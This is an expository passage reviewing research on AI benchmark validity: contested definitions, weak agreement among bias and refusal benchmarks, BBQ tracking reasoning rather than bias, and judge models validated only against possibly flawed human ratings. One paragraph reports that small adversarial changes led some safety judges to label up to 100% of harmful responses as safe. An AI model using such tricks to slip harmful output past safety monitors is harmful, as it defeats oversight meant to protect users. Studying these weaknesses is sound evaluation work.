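*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models, from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded how it defined and measured its target.

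About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions contested, meaning that the target had many possible definitions or no clear one. This implies that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks for alignment, which test properties such as harmlessness, often had contested targets.

Deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes judgement. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their average kappa was 0.52 across all the questions in the review, so the percentages are approximate. Most of the benchmarks scored answers at least partly by comparing them with a key, while only 13% used human ratings and 17% used judge models. Vague targets are therefore also a problem for people who don't buy ratings.

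Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even if an argument that the tasks were realistic counts as evidence. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but among benchmarks of refusal, bias or the ability to detect unsafe content, correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative.

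These weak correlations show that a model's rank for "bias" may depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. The benchmarks may still be well made, because two teams can define bias differently and both measure it well.

Desai and colleagues also found that the BBQ benchmark may measure the wrong construct. It tests for bias with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy ranks on BBQ were more closely related to their ranks on reasoning benchmarks than to their ranks on other bias benchmarks.

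Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs that both used a judge model tended to rank models alike. Sharing this scoring method predicted similar rankings better than claiming to measure the same thing did. The judge models may not be the cause, since these benchmarks also asked for free-form answers. But this is the pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about, in which the method affects the scores more than the property being measured does.

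### Judge models inherit the problem

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted judge models before establishing that the models were valid. Most early studies relied on convergent validity, meaning they took a correlation between a judge model's scores and human ratings as evidence that the judge worked. This evidence is only as convincing as the human ratings. If people overlook errors in confident answers, a judge model that overlooks the same errors will match their ratings better than one that finds the errors.

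A judge model and the human raters it is compared with may be rating different properties. SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries, defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences, and its raters scored it from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three later papers that used SummEval to test judge models. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave the judge no definition. The third used the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. A high correlation with SummEval's ratings would be hard to interpret in any of these cases.

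They also cite evidence against the discriminant validity of judge models, which often score by a different version of a criterion from the one in their instructions and confuse properties such as fluency and relevance. In one study of safety judges, small changes designed to fool the judges led some to classify up to 100% of harmful responses as safe. This worst-case result doesn't measure ordinary error rates, and newer judges may do better.

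An automatic scorer that many people use can become the standard for everyone else. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity. A widely used benchmark relies on Perspective, whose scores became an accepted measure of toxicity despite known conceptual flaws and biases. A new measure that corrected those flaws would agree less well with Perspective, and could look worse as a result.

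Human raters share several of these faults, as the experiments on confident answers show, so using them instead of a judge model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Some checks are also easier to run on a judge model. For example, a team can take 200 answers, rewrite them in a more confident tone without changing any facts, and count how many verdicts change. The same judge model can rate both versions in separate runs, but people might remember the originals, so the team would need a second group of raters.
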